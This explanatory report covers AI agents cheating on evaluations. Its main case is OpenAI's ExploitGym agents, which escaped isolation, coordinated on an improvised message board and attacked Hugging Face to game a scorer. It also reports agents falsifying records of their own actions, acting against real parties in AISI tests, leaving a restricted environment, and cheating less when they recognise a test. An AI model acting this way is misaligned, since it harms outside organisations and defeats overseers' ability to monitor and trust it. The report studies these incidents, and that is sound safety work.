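An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats in four. Its success rate is

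cheating counts as failure: 3/10 = 30%

cheating runs left out: 3/6 = 50%

cheating counts as success: 7/10 = 70%

The model's time horizon is 16 hours if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, shorter if it counts them as failures, and longer if it counts them as successes.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding loopholes.

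METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The same model was unremarkable in AISI's tests, where its cheating rate fell between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a model that cheats often in one set of tests may not do so in another. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

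METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and concealment, the monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Events at OpenAI over the next few weeks weakened the argument that its monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies.

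### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to attack a program through a specific weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the open internet, but some agents improvised a message board and got online. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

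Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

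According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, though there had been earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

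Impossible tasks were an important part of the explanation. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions online instead of doing the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The second explanation fits the sequence of events better, because the agents had already found a way to produce the correct flag for any task before the attack began. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

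That conclusion was wrong. The scorer OpenAI used did not read the agents' records, so Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags. The boat in CoastRunners circled because the game awarded points for it, whereas the ExploitGym agents attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist. OpenAI calls their behaviour reward hacking, but the attack is better described as attempted reward hacking, since it gained the agents nothing that the actual scorer required.

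In their reasoning, the agents also acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group fool the scorer, and because they tended to help other agents. Some ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. A system pursuing only a high score for itself seems unlikely to take that risk, though some of these agents had already concluded that the scorer would disqualify them. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that this habit spread to unofficial channels.

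In about 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the account of their own actions. All the cases they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the records OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

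### What the investigations could establish

The evidence that the attack happened is strong, since a real company suffered the break-in and OpenAI accepted responsibility, but the evidence about motives is weaker. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made errors and took the agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

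They also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own account of the causes is therefore the best available.

OpenAI searched the reasoning its models had produced in earlier training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that led to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Faults in other tasks had also led to agents being rewarded for probing systems they were not supposed to touch.

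This explanation is plausible, and the experiments that trained models on exploitable tasks support it. But OpenAI did not train a second model without the faulty tasks to see whether it behaved better. Other things also changed during training, including the model's general ability. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry should settle, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take months.

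The number of attackers does not give a rate of misconduct either. Seven hundred of the board's 1,200 users took part, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. Hundreds of the attackers joined after one agent had found a way in and told the others, so the attack is closer to a single event than to 700 independent decisions to cheat.

### From tests to ordinary use

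AISI had a similar incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in one of its routine hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. One attempt may include several actions, and two challenges are a very small sample of tasks, so these figures don't establish a misconduct rate of 16%.

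Ordinary users get models with more safeguards. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The experiments covered only hacking tasks, so they do not measure how often a model cheats when asked to repair a program or analyse data.

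Test results may also understate cheating in ordinary use if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task with a planted shortcut, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. In CheatBench, agents that suspected a test cheated more, but peralice's result is better evidence of how test awareness affects cheating because peralice changed only the prompt.

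The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating score on a recognisable test is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Fable 5.2 gamed 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests. In some runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the model had misreported numbers in its own code, but its explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong when peralice looked at them.

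Some reports come from settings closer to everyday work. The Next Web reports that a model built for long tasks, which OpenAI was using internally, broke out of its restricted environment and posted results to a public code repository that OpenAI had put off limits. The Center for AI Safety first noticed shortcuts while testing agents on freelance jobs, before it built CheatBench. IT Brew describes an agent that uses an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A client who only wanted a picture might never notice, so customer complaints would be a poor way to count such cases.

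METR (2026) has begun to collect incidents involving agents and record how far each agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to avoid detection. The cases come from companies' published documents about new models, their private reports, and METR's own tests. Like the older catalogs, the collection depends on what people notice and choose to report. A company that monitors its models closely and discloses what it finds will supply more cases than one that does neither, even if its models behave better.
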